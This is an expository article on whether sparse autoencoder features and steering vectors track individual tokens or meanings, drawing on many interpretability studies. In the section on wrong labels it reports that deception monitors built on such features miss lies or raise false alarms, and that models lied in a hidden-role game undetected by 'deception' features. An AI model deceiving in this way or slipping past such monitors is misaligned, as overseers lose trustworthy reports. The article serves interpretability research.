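# Meaning or token identity in sparse autoencoder steering vectors, and how to test the difference

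## Sparse autoencoders, steering, and the two things a feature could track

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on a language model's internal activity to split it into many simpler parts, called features. Each feature has a direction, which is a vector with the same number of dimensions as the model's internal vectors. Steering means adding this direction to the model's internal vectors while it generates text, which often changes the text.

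People label features after training, with names such as "banking" or "deception", and rely on those labels when they monitor or steer a model. But a feature may respond to particular words, or make the model write particular words, and have little to do with the concept those words usually express. Example texts tend to hide this kind of labeling error.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) studied three models with vocabularies ranging from 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 Small to 256,000 in Gemma 2 2B. Each token is a specific string of characters, so "bank", "Bank" and "bank" with a space in front are usually separate tokens.

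The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, which depends only on which vocabulary item the token is. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and information from the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the current vector. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score, or logit, per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

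Every layer adds to the same running vector, so what a middle layer adds can still reach the output matrix. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason it makes sense to compare a mid-layer vector with the output matrix.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more features than it has neurons, and so spreads each one over many neurons. An SAE tries to undo the mixing. Take x, the residual-stream vector at one token and one layer. The SAE computes

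z = activation(W_enc x + b_enc)

x ≈ b_dec + Σ z_i f_i

The first line is the encoder. Row i of W_enc is a pattern that the encoder compares with x, and b_enc shifts how strong the match must be. The activation function sets weaker matches to zero. The result, z_i, is the activation of feature i, and the feature "fires" on a token when z_i is above zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds x as a constant vector b_dec plus a weighted sum of decoder directions f_i.

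The training loss has one term that penalises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction, and another that penalises activity so that only a few features fire on any one token. Some newer designs drop the second penalty and cap the number of active features instead. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then an Anthropic production model. The largest had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The loss contains no term for meaning. Training favours whatever directions reconstruct the activations accurately with little feature activity, so if a direction for one particular word helps, the SAE will learn it.

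### Steering and the logit lens

To steer with feature i, one adds its decoder direction to the residual stream during generation:

x' = x + α f_i

The number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the feature, and setting α to −z_i removes exactly what the feature contributed, which is one form of ablation.

In practice, steering is often done slightly differently. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, run x through the encoder, raise z_i by s times the largest activation present, and decode. Because the decoder is linear, the result is the ordinary reconstruction plus (s × largest activation) × f_i. This matches the steering equation except that the reconstruction replaces x, which removes the part of x that the SAE failed to capture. A change in the output could come partly from that loss.

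Steering strength also matters. In a 2024 evaluation of feature steering, Anthropic varied its steering factor from −20 to 20 and found that the model's general abilities held up only between about −5 and 5. These values are specific to that set-up, but every steering experiment has some such range, and outside it the output degrades for reasons unrelated to what the feature represents.

The logit lens gives a cheap forecast of what a direction will promote. One treats f_i as if it were the final residual vector, applies the model's last normalisation step (LN), and multiplies by the output matrix:

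token scores for feature i = W_Uᵀ LN(f_i)

The tokens at the top of the list are those whose scores f_i raises most. If we ignore normalisation, adding α f_i just before the output raises a token's score by α times the dot product of f_i with that token's column. The lens therefore measures the direct path from the feature to the output and leaves out how later layers respond to the changed vector. For a direction from an early layer, that response can be most of the effect.

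The forecast is fairly accurate for features with a coherent list of top tokens. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested 100 such features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They removed each feature on the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in its top token's score. For comparison, they removed a feature of matched size that fired at the same position but had no coherent list. Removing the feature with a coherent list changed the score more in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for these features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

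### "Bank" as a word and "bank" as a meaning

Token identity is which vocabulary item a token is, regardless of what it means in context. Semantic content is what a passage means, and it survives synonyms, paraphrase and translation. A feature that fires on "bank" in a sentence about a savings account could equally be tracking the token or the meaning. The other rows of this idealised table give cases that distinguish the two.

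| Text the model reads | Feature that tracks the token "bank" | Feature that tracks the financial meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "She opened an account at the bank" | fires | fires |
| "She owed money to the lender" | silent | fires |
| "Elle a un compte à la banque" | silent | fires |
| "They sat on the river bank" | fires | silent |

Real cases are less clear-cut. A lender isn't always a bank, so even a feature that tracks meaning might well respond more weakly to "lender". "Banque" shares its first letters with "bank", so a translation into another script would be a cleaner test. A feature may also require both the token and the meaning, and fire on "bank" only in financial contexts.

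Liu and Han traced the word "bank" through GPT-2 Small, using a paragraph in which it occurs four times, twice in the financial sense and twice in the river sense. They used independent component analysis, which finds statistically unusual directions without training an SAE. Their directions are therefore not SAE features, but they describe the same kind of activations that an SAE has to decompose. All four occurrences were identical at the embedding because they are the same token. In later layers they differed. The first financial "bank" had components for finance and investment, while the "bank" in "grassy bank" had components for water, place and sitting down.

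In the fourth occurrence, "of earth" came after "bank", and the preceding text was only about counters and vaults, so the token's components stayed partly financial. Context can change what a feature does at a token only if it comes before that token, which is easy to overlook when writing test sentences. A test can therefore use "river bank" but not "bank of the river".

In the same model, one component stayed near zero in a sentence about a library. In a sentence about a trip, it rose at "bank" and remained active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Liu and Han interpret it as a direction that tracks financial context. The continued activity counts against a detector for the single token "bank", which would have spiked once, but one sentence cannot rule out a detector for a list of money words.

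SAE features can track either a token or a meaning. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that fires on "cookies" whether the word refers to baked goods or the data websites store; a different training method produced separate features for the two. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, found separate features for two senses of "space" in GPT-2 Small. They took the most active feature at the word in each of two contexts and applied the logit lens. The top tokens included "flight" and "gravity" for astronauts in outer space, and "Layout" and "vacated" for the space between someone's teeth. The senses separated better from about the sixth of twelve layers onward. Templeton and colleagues reported many features in Claude 3 Sonnet that follow a meaning across languages, some of which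 also fired on images although the SAE had trained only on text.

### What makes it fire, and what it makes the model write

So far the "bank" example has concerned the *input question*, which is what makes a feature fire. The *output question* is what the model writes when someone adds the feature's direction. The two involve different SAE weights. The encoder row determines when z_i is above zero, while the decoder direction f_i is added to the residual stream. Only f_i appears in the steering equation, so replacing the encoder row with any other would leave the steering vector unchanged.

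Liu and Deng describe a feature as a pair of parts, one that reads from the residual stream and one that writes into it, and note that either can be interpretable without the other. Arad and colleagues similarly distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input, from output features, which have an understandable effect on its output. Templeton and colleagues had already separated two claims that each need their own evidence: that the concept is present when the feature fires, and that changing the activation produces the relevant behaviour.

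The inputs that activate a feature can differ from what the feature does when added to the residual stream, because a language model is trained to predict the next token. After reading "bank", it is useful for the model to write information about likely next tokens, such as "account" or "loan", into the stream. A feature could therefore fire on only one token and still make the model write about finance in general when added to the stream. Conversely, a feature could fire throughout any discussion of lending, in several languages, but only raise the score of the word "bank" in the output. The label "banking feature" would fit only the first feature's effect on the output and only the inputs that activate the second.

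The share of features that line up with tokens varies with depth. Liu and Deng compared encoder rows with the token embeddings, and decoder directions with the output matrix, and counted how many features matched a coherent group of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, many encoder rows matched in the first layers, but almost none did after the first third of the network. The share of decoder directions that matched started near zero and passed 50% at the last layer. In the Gemma models, encoder rows and decoder directions gave nearly the same curve, high at both ends of the network and lower in the middle. Those models use one matrix for both embedding and output, and their encoder rows and decoder directions are similar.

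Tokens can form a coherent group without sharing a meaning. One Gemma-2-9B feature in Liu and Deng's sample promotes "your" and its equivalents in Thai, Korean and Lithuanian, which a spelling rule could not produce. Another promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh" and "EXC", which share little besides letters. Their criterion counts both features as "semantic", so it is broader than the definition of semantic content above.

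### What a wrong label does

Most labels describe what activates a feature, based only on a sample of text. The procedure in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) is typical. It collects the texts that activate a feature most, condenses them into a short summary of evidence, and generates a label from that summary. The paper treats these labels as aids to interpretation and warns against taking them as definitive names. If "bank" nearly always means the financial kind in the sampled text, the top examples for a feature that tracks the token will be about money rather than rivers, and "banking" will look like an excellent label.

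Anthropic used SAE features, among other tools, to investigate model behaviour in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on that card, mentions a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" that fires on terms like "dishonest". That description alone doesn't show whether the feature tracks guilt or words associated with it.

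A monitor that relies on a feature tracking a token rather than a meaning will raise false alarms and miss cases. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of backtracking, where a model abandons a blocked route and tries another. A feature for the token "wait" misses backtracking when the model doesn't write the word, and fires on "Please wait by the entrance", where there is no backtracking. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, reports false alarms for deception. In its tests, probes (classifiers trained on a model's activations) often flagged honest material that resembled deception on the surface, such as sarcasm or a request to translate someone else's lie.

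If a steering vector labeled "honesty" only raised the scores of "honest" and "truth", the model would talk about honesty more but lie as often as before. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like this kind of failure. In its experiments, 38 models played a hidden-role game where lying about one's team helps to win, and all of them lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not activate during most of the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related features up or down did not stop the lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

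The samples were small (2 to 30 trials per model), and DeLeeuw and colleagues present the work as preliminary. Their result also fits more than one explanation. A feature for deception words would not activate during a lie that contains no such words. Neither would a feature for stories about betrayal, which does track a concept, but not the one needed for monitoring.

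## Why sparse autoencoders learn features for particular tokens

A direction for a single word helps an SAE reconstruct activations because the current token's identity makes up a large and predictable part of most activations.

### How much of an activation is the current token

Later layers add to the token's embedding without replacing it, so much of the token's identity tends to survive. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2024) compared the vector at the end of a 128-token prompt with the vectors the model produces when it reads each token in its vocabulary on its own. Across about 38,000 prompts, the closest match was the prompt's own last token more than 20% of the time at every layer of every model they tested, including Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens. They also trained one vector per token to help an SAE reconstruct activations. In GPT-2 Small, the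 trained vector closest to the activation was the one for the last token 98% of the time at layer 5 and 88% at layer 10.

The token matters more for reconstruction than for prediction. The single-token vector is close to the full activation in squared distance, but the model predicts much worse when given only that vector. Because the SAE's loss measures squared distance, the SAE can reduce it a lot by reconstructing the part of the activation that comes from the token, even where the model's next prediction depends on the smaller part that came from context.

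Token frequency also leads SAEs to learn features for particular tokens. An SAE trains on the activation at every position, so its training data includes the vector for "the" millions of times and any particular long context perhaps once. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that about 2,000 short token sequences in a web-text corpus can outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one. They also found that SAEs reconstruct activations at common tokens more accurately than at rare ones.

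A sparse autoencoder can reduce its reconstruction error efficiently by learning a feature for one common token, because this adds one active feature where the token occurs and none elsewhere. A feature for a meaning has to work across many wordings, whose activations may have only a small part in common.

### Stable cues and variable wording

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, proved a version of this for an idealised SAE. Their example is text in which a model reasons step by step. Such text often contains a recurring word like "wait", while the reasoning itself takes many forms. They write the activation as

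h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of the stable cue, such as the token "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g represents everything that varies between wordings of the same reasoning. It is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, all at right angles to v₁ and to each other. The squared length of g averages 1, so the spread part b g has an average squared length, or energy, of b².

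Ma and colleagues then assume the best possible dictionary, with one decoder direction for the cue and one for each of the other k − 1 directions. Without a penalty on activity, this SAE would reconstruct h perfectly. With a penalty of strength λ, it chooses the activations z that minimise

‖h − Σ zᵢ vᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

Because the directions are at right angles, each activation can be solved for separately. It equals the component of h along its direction, shrunk towards zero by λ/2. If the component is smaller than λ/2, the activation is zero.

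The cue loses little: its activation is a − λ/2. Each component of the spread part has a typical size of b/√(k − 1), which gets smaller as the number of dimensions grows, while the cut-off stays at λ/2. With enough dimensions, almost every component falls below the cut-off and disappears. The theorem says that the expected energy recovered from the spread part is at most b² Ψ(u), where

Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u

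u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The quantity u is the cut-off divided by the typical size of a component. The table uses invented values, λ/b = 0.2 and a = b, so that the cue and the spread part start with the same energy.

| Dimensions of the spread part (k − 1) | u | Upper bound on energy recovered from the spread part | Exact expected value | Energy recovered from the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.48 b² | 0.15 b² | 0.81 b² |
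| 400 | 2 | 0.054 b² | 0.012 b² | 0.81 b² |
| 900 | 3 | 0.003 b² | 0.0004 b² | 0.81 b² |

The energy that the SAE recovers from the spread part is several times smaller than the bound allows. In this example, the SAE recovers 81% of the cue's energy regardless of how many dimensions the spread part occupies, and it recovers almost none of the spread part's energy when that part occupies 900 dimensions.

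Similarly, SAEs that keep only the K largest activations recover at most a fraction K/(k − 1) × (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2) of the spread part's energy. An SAE that kept 10 activations out of 900 (again invented numbers) could recover at most about 19%.

In feature absorption, a specific feature, such as one for the word "short", activates in place of a broader feature that overlaps with it, such as "starts with s". Here the directions don't overlap, but the SAE still drops the spread part because representing it takes too many active features.

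The model is simpler than a real SAE, which has to learn its directions. Those directions overlap, and the encoder only approximates the best activations. Differences between paraphrases are also more structured than random noise. Most importantly, the theorem's distinction is between what is stable and what varies, not between word and meaning. If a meaning adds the same direction to the activation whatever the wording, that direction counts as a cue and the SAE keeps it. The features in Claude 3 Sonnet that follow a meaning across languages could have arisen this way.

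The theorem therefore predicts token features only where a token is the most stable thing the examples share. Ma and colleagues use it to motivate their experiments, in which they inserted such tokens into unrelated text. They also acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case it would be wrong to call any single one a reasoning feature.

### How many features track a single token

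Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million public SAE features from six models for single-token features. These are features whose activation is dominated by one vocabulary item and its variants. For each feature they took the 20 tokens that activate it most and applied three tests:

- **Gap ratio.** If v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations, (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ must be at least 0.3. The top token must therefore beat the runner-up clearly.
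- **Lexical purity.** At least 60% of the 20 places must go to the same word, counting variants such as capitals and plurals.
- **Complete word.** The top token must begin with the marker for a new word, which rules out word fragments.

One feature that passes is in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small and responds most to "triangle". Its other top tokens are "triangles", "Triangle" and "triangular". It has a gap ratio of 0.51 and a purity of 0.91.

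By these tests, the prevalence of single-token features is 1.48% in GPT-2 Small, 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. It is close to zero in LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs, for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. These percentages overstate the share of all features, because Cho and colleagues divide the count from all layers by the number of features in one layer. In GPT-2 Small, 364 of 294,912 features are single-token features, or 0.12%.

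Of those 364 features, 331 (91%) are in layer 0. Cho and colleagues attribute this to layer 0 representing token identity before attention brings in information from other positions. If so, every feature in that layer can depend only on the token and its position, yet just 331 of the layer's 24,576 features pass. The rest presumably respond to groups of tokens, or to one word in several forms. A feature that fired equally strongly on "bank" and "Bank" would have a gap ratio of zero and fail, even though it tracks a word.

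The strict tests therefore undercount dependence on tokens. Dropping the complete-word rule raises the GPT-2 Small count from 364 to 4,227, and also lowering the other two thresholds to 0.2 and 0.5 raises it to 7,171. Dooms and Wilhelm used a much looser criterion on layer 8 of the same public SAEs, where Cho and colleagues found a single feature. They gave the model one token at a time and found that 76% of features fired on at least one token.

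Neither number is a good estimate of how many features track tokens. A feature for financial language might well fire on "bank" alone, and Dooms and Wilhelm's 76% would include it. They also compared decoder directions with their trained token vectors, in SAEs of their own. About 25% of features in a large SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.9 with one of these vectors, and up to 66% did in smaller SAEs. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

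The near-zero figure for LlamaScope is partly due to the detector. Cho and colleagues explain that converting these SAEs to a different activation function changed their activation values, which the first two tests rely on. A second detector, which compares decoder directions with token embeddings, found 2,872 candidates in the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, and all of them fired on the predicted token at least once. However, this detector accepts only features above the 99th percentile of their layer, so it can identify at most 1% of the features in each layer. Its counts for Gemma-2-2B are fairly even across layers, but with that limit they could hardly show a peak like the one in GPT-2 Small.

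SAEs do not simply learn one feature per frequent token. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, 66.5% of single-token features correspond to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, compared with 26.7% of other features. Only 5.7% of single-token features correspond to the thousand most common tokens, compared with 20.4% of other features. Cho and colleagues suggest that mid-frequency words are common enough to get their own feature, while the model handles words like "the" through context, but they did not test this. Alternatively, an SAE may split a very common word among several features, one for each kind of context, and these may fail the tests for single-token features.

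The single-token features also differ in their decoder directions, which the three tests don't measure. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine similarity between two of these directions is 0.103, compared with 0.022 for other features. Cho and colleagues describe this as 4.7 times tighter clustering, although the directions are still nearly perpendicular. Each direction also points towards the embedding of its own token, with an average similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.39 for other features.

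The logit lens result matters most for steering. For 89% of single-token features, the token that activates the feature most is also the one its decoder direction promotes most, compared with 12% of other features. Steering with a single-token feature will therefore mainly raise one token's score, at least along the direct path to the output. The logit lens result is not independent of the embedding result, because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and output. When Cho and colleagues removed single-token features during a forward pass, the corresponding token's score fell in most of the layers they tested.

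Automatic labels often don't show that a feature responds to a single token. Only 64% of single-token features had a label that contained the token. Some of the other labels may use a variant of the word, but someone who reads only the remaining labels could think those features track a concept.

### Token features in models that have learned nothing

If token features come from the data and the SAE's objective, they should appear even in a language model with random weights. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested this in such a model, with one layer, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The SAE found many single-token features, for tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". It also found features that they could not interpret, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code.

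In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on several randomised versions. In one version, they replaced every weight, including the embeddings, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token occurred.

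They then scored the features' automatic labels using fuzzing. A language model writes a label for a feature, then receives texts with some tokens highlighted and predicts from the label whether those tokens activate the feature. Trained and randomised models had similar scores in many settings, and the scores were closest in the larger models. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower. The control scored near chance.

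The randomised control models help explain the result. They have learned nothing about language, but they still start from the same vector each time the same token appears. That consistency seems to be enough for an SAE to find features that a label can describe. "Fires on this token" is also about the easiest label to write and check, which would raise the scores.

A second measurement supports this reading. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is low when a feature fires on one or a few tokens and high when it fires on many. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise. So a token feature needs no learned meaning, but the wider-ranging features in later layers do seem to depend on training. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than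 in a random one, only that average label scores can't show the difference.

Simple algebra may partly explain how the structure survives random layers. If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions, which an SAE could learn instead. In small simulations, a random network with a nonlinear step sometimes made activations easier to describe with few active features.

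Some other measures do separate trained models from random ones. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included a random model in their SAE benchmark, *SAEBench*. The random model's SAE features did about as well as, or worse than, classifiers trained directly on the residual stream, which Karvonen and colleagues take as a sign that the SAE had found no meaningful abstract features. On another test, which measures how selectively a few features affect such classifiers, SAEs on the random model scored higher than those on the trained one. Karvonen and colleagues warn that they designed these metrics to compare SAEs on the same model.

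*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting point. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the feature labels again scored well, but the features did not recur from one SAE to the next. This is slightly puzzling if the features track tokens, since the tokens are the same in every run. One possible reason is that an SAE with 16,384 features cannot have one for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and each run ends up with a different selection or grouping.

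### Changing what the SAE has to reconstruct

If token features result from the training objective, a different objective should produce fewer of them. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this in 2024 with what they called tokenized SAEs. They added a lookup table T with one vector per token:

x ≈ b_dec + Σ zᵢ fᵢ + T[t]

Here t is the current token. The table supplies the typical vector for that token, so the features only have to represent what context adds. The table's entries start as the activations for single tokens and are then adjusted during training. The encoder is unchanged and still receives all of x.

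On GPT-2 Small, these SAEs generally needed only about an eighth of the training to preserve the model's predictions as well as ordinary SAEs. In a blind comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features for complexity, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one SAE design and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. The sample was small, and the scorers had proposed the method themselves. The new SAEs tended to have more features that never fire.

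A commenter on the post pointed out that the table adds about 50,000 vectors, so the comparison should be with an ordinary SAE that has as many extra features. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that their small tokenized SAE still beat an ordinary one eight times wider. They conceded that the larger SAE was improving slightly faster when training stopped.

They had also tried removing the token directions from the encoder's input altogether. As a side effect, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which normally fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" when the earlier words fit, tended not to fire on those tokens. The feature relied on token identity as part of recognising a meaning, so showing that a feature uses token identity does not by itself show that it tracks only the token.

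In a more recent approach, Wang and colleagues average the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and train the SAE to reconstruct that average, so each token contributes only a small share. They compared this with an ordinary SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same training text. They sampled 1,000 random features from each SAE and looked at ten passages that strongly activated each feature. A feature passed if at least six of its passages shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. They report that 34.8% of features passed with averaging and 17.2% without.

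The doubling supports the view that reconstructing one token at a time favours surface detail. The other 82.8% of features in the ordinary SAE do not necessarily track tokens, because a feature with no clear pattern would also fail. Word identity can also remain after averaging, since a word that recurs throughout a passage can make up a large part of the average.

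## How keywords enter the making of a steering vector

An SAE learns its features without a list of words, but steering with it requires finding the right feature among tens of thousands. That search often starts from words people associate with the behaviour. One can look for features that fire near those words or whose decoder directions promote them. Steering vectors built without an SAE also depend on words, because they come from prompts that differ in wording.

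### Features that fire near listed words

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) looked for reasoning features in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They compared how often each word occurs in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and in reference solutions to the same problems. They took the words with the largest difference, removed most of those that are common in books, and picked ten by hand: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

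Their metric, ReasonScore, compares a feature's activity near these words with its activity elsewhere:

ReasonScoreᵢ = [μ(i, R) / Σⱼ μ(j, R)] · Hᵢ^α − μ(i, not R) / Σⱼ μ(j, not R)

R is the set of positions from two tokens before a listed word to three after it. μ(i, R) is the average activation of feature i at those positions, and dividing it by the sum over all features gives feature i's share of the activation there. The last fraction is its share at all other positions. Hᵢ is an entropy that measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words, from 0 if it all belongs to one word to 1 if the spread is perfectly even. The exponent α, which Galichin and colleagues set to 0.7, controls how much an uneven spread lowers the score.

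Token identity enters through R, which depends only on which words appear in the text. The entropy term penalizes single-token features. If a feature is equally active near two of the ten words and inactive near the rest, H is 0.30 and the first term shrinks to 43% of its value. But a feature that detects all ten words and nothing else gets the full value, so the entropy term cannot exclude it. The windows also overlap, so in "But wait, let me check", a feature that fires only on "wait" gets credit for three listed words.

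The last fraction lowers the scores of features that track a meaning. A feature for hesitation in any wording would also fire on "I'm not sure that's right", which would lower its score because no listed word is nearby.

Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 highest-scoring features and judged by hand that 46 tracked uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Steering with some of these improved the model's answers. The best result on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was a rise from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30.

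Writing the words may itself improve the model's answers, so better answers do not show that a feature tracks reasoning. When Galichin and colleagues stopped the model from writing the ten words, its AIME accuracy fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. Banning ten random words instead lowered it to 48.6% on average. They conclude that these words play a functional role in the model's reasoning. If so, a feature that only made the model write "wait" more often might also improve its answers.

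Another of their experiments is harder to explain if the features are word detectors. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no reasoning training, and after they trained it further on reasoning text, only 4% of the 46 features had a match in it. After further training on the reasoning model's activations for such text, 60% did. A detector for "wait" should appear in both cases, because both models process the word. However, a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and reasoning training may have rotated a word's direction too far to meet that threshold. Galichin and colleagues also give no figures for features with low ReasonScores, which might have failed to match just as often.

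### Features that promote listed words

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) select features by their output instead. Their method, SAE-Steering, finds one feature for each of five reasoning strategies.

To get keywords, one of the researchers read 100 responses by Qwen3-8B to old AIME problems and collected 50 passages that showed each strategy. They took the 20 most frequent words in each collection, removed neutral ones such as "the", and kept those that seemed to reflect the strategy.

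| Strategy | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Backtracking | back, earlier, initial, previous |
| Hypothesis reasoning | assume, if, maybe, perhaps, suppose |
| Multi-perspective verification | another, approach, case, example |
| Problem understanding | problem, question, reads, says, statement |
| Procedural planning | decomposition, let, need, planning |

They then applied the logit lens, without the normalisation step, to all features at once:

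L = W_decᵀ U

The columns of W_dec are the decoder directions, and U is the output matrix. Row i of L therefore lists how much feature i raises or lowers each token's score. For each feature, Fang and colleagues looked at the ten tokens with the highest values. They kept the feature if at least two of the ten were keywords for the strategy and each of those keywords had a value above 0.1. This left 143 of 65,536 features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 357 in Qwen3-8B.

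At this stage, token identity is the only criterion. Requiring two keywords makes it harder for single-token features to pass, but a feature could still pass with two close synonyms, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". If different spellings count as separate tokens, "another" and "Another" would also be enough.

In the second stage, Fang and colleagues tested how each remaining feature affected behaviour. For each of 50 partly written responses, they generated the next 512 tokens with and without steering on the feature. GPT-4o counted how often the strategy appeared in each version, and steering was considered successful if it raised the count. The researchers used the feature with the highest success rate.

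This stage could reject a feature that only scatters keywords through the text. But a judge might count "let me try another approach" as verification even when no other approach follows. LLM judges agreed with human annotators on 82% of 200 outputs, but the same phrases could mislead people too.

### What the gap over boosted keywords supports

Fang and colleagues tested the chosen features on new problems, with three language models voting on each result. Control effectiveness, the share of successful cases, averaged 0.76 on AIME and 0.87 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. By comparison, raising the keywords' scores directly, which they call logit boosting, reached 0.41 and 0.49. The gap was smallest for hypothesis reasoning on AIME, at 0.09 in both models, and largest for problem understanding in the DeepSeek model, at 0.67.

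Fang and colleagues conclude that the features encode strategy concepts and do more than promote keywords. Logit boosting is a baseline that uses only token identity, so the gap suggests that the features do more than raise the scores of four or five keywords. But the SAE sits on the last layer, so the features could still work entirely by promoting tokens.

If Fang and colleagues add the feature to that layer's output, as their notation suggests, only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after it. In both models, the normalisation divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, r, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight from a vector g. The scores after steering are then

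new scores = (r / r′) × [old scores + (α / r) × Uᵀ(g ⊙ fᵢ)]

Here α is the steering strength, r′ is the size of the steered vector, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The factor r/r′ is the same for every token, so it does not change which token scores highest, and in these tests the model always wrote the highest-scoring token. Steering therefore had the same effect as adding a fixed list of token scores at every step, with only the overall scale depending on context.

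At the last layer, SAE steering is itself a form of logit boosting. It applies a learned list of score changes that covers the whole vocabulary and can lower scores as well as raise them. The comparison shows that this list works better than boosting a few handpicked words equally, but it can't show that the model processes the feature as a concept, because no layers remain to process it.

In one example from Fang and colleagues, the unsteered model was testing one value of m after another. When keywords were boosted, it wrote "let me check m=another value" and carried on in the same way. When it was steered with the feature, it wrote "Alternatively, maybe I can think of another approach". Fang and colleagues interpret this as a real change of strategy. A better token list could produce the same result, because a new approach is a likely continuation once a sentence starts with "Alternatively".

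The comparison was uneven in other ways. Fang and colleagues tuned the strength for each feature, starting at 15 and lowering it until the output stopped repeating, but they do not state how strongly they boosted the keywords. They also chose each feature as the best of several candidates on the validation set, but describe no similar selection for the boosted words.

Their results for other layers are more informative. In Qwen3-8B, the best features worked about equally well from the middle of the network onward. A vector added at layer 23 passes through twelve more layers, so its effect on the token scores can vary with context. One could measure the vector's average effect on these scores and add that average directly to them, at equal strength. If the vector still worked better than this fixed boost, its effect would depend on how later layers respond to it in context.

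Fang and colleagues also compared their first stage with ReasonScore, keeping the same number of features. In the DeepSeek model, 61% of the features selected by output could control a strategy, compared with 33% of those selected by ReasonScore. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52% and 27%. This fits the distinction that Arad and colleagues draw between input and output features. Selection by output also has an advantage at the last layer, because the logit lens is most accurate there.

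### Changing the keywords

To test how much the choice of keywords matters, Fang and colleagues gave three language models a description of problem understanding and five examples, and asked each for ten keywords. Each model produced at least three of the five original words. Fang and colleagues report that the first stage still recalled the target features with the overlapping words, and also with five new ones: "asks", "given", "clarify", "clarifying" and "states".

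This is roughly a meaning-preserving swap, and the result counts against the idea that the features promote only one word. But "states" is closely related to "statement", "asks" goes naturally with "question", and "clarify" and "clarifying" are forms of one word. If a feature's top ten tokens include several words for talking about a problem, either list will match it. The test also covers only one strategy and only the first stage. Since the swap recalled the same features, it yields no new steering vectors to compare, and it doesn't show whether a feature carries anything beyond a group of related words.

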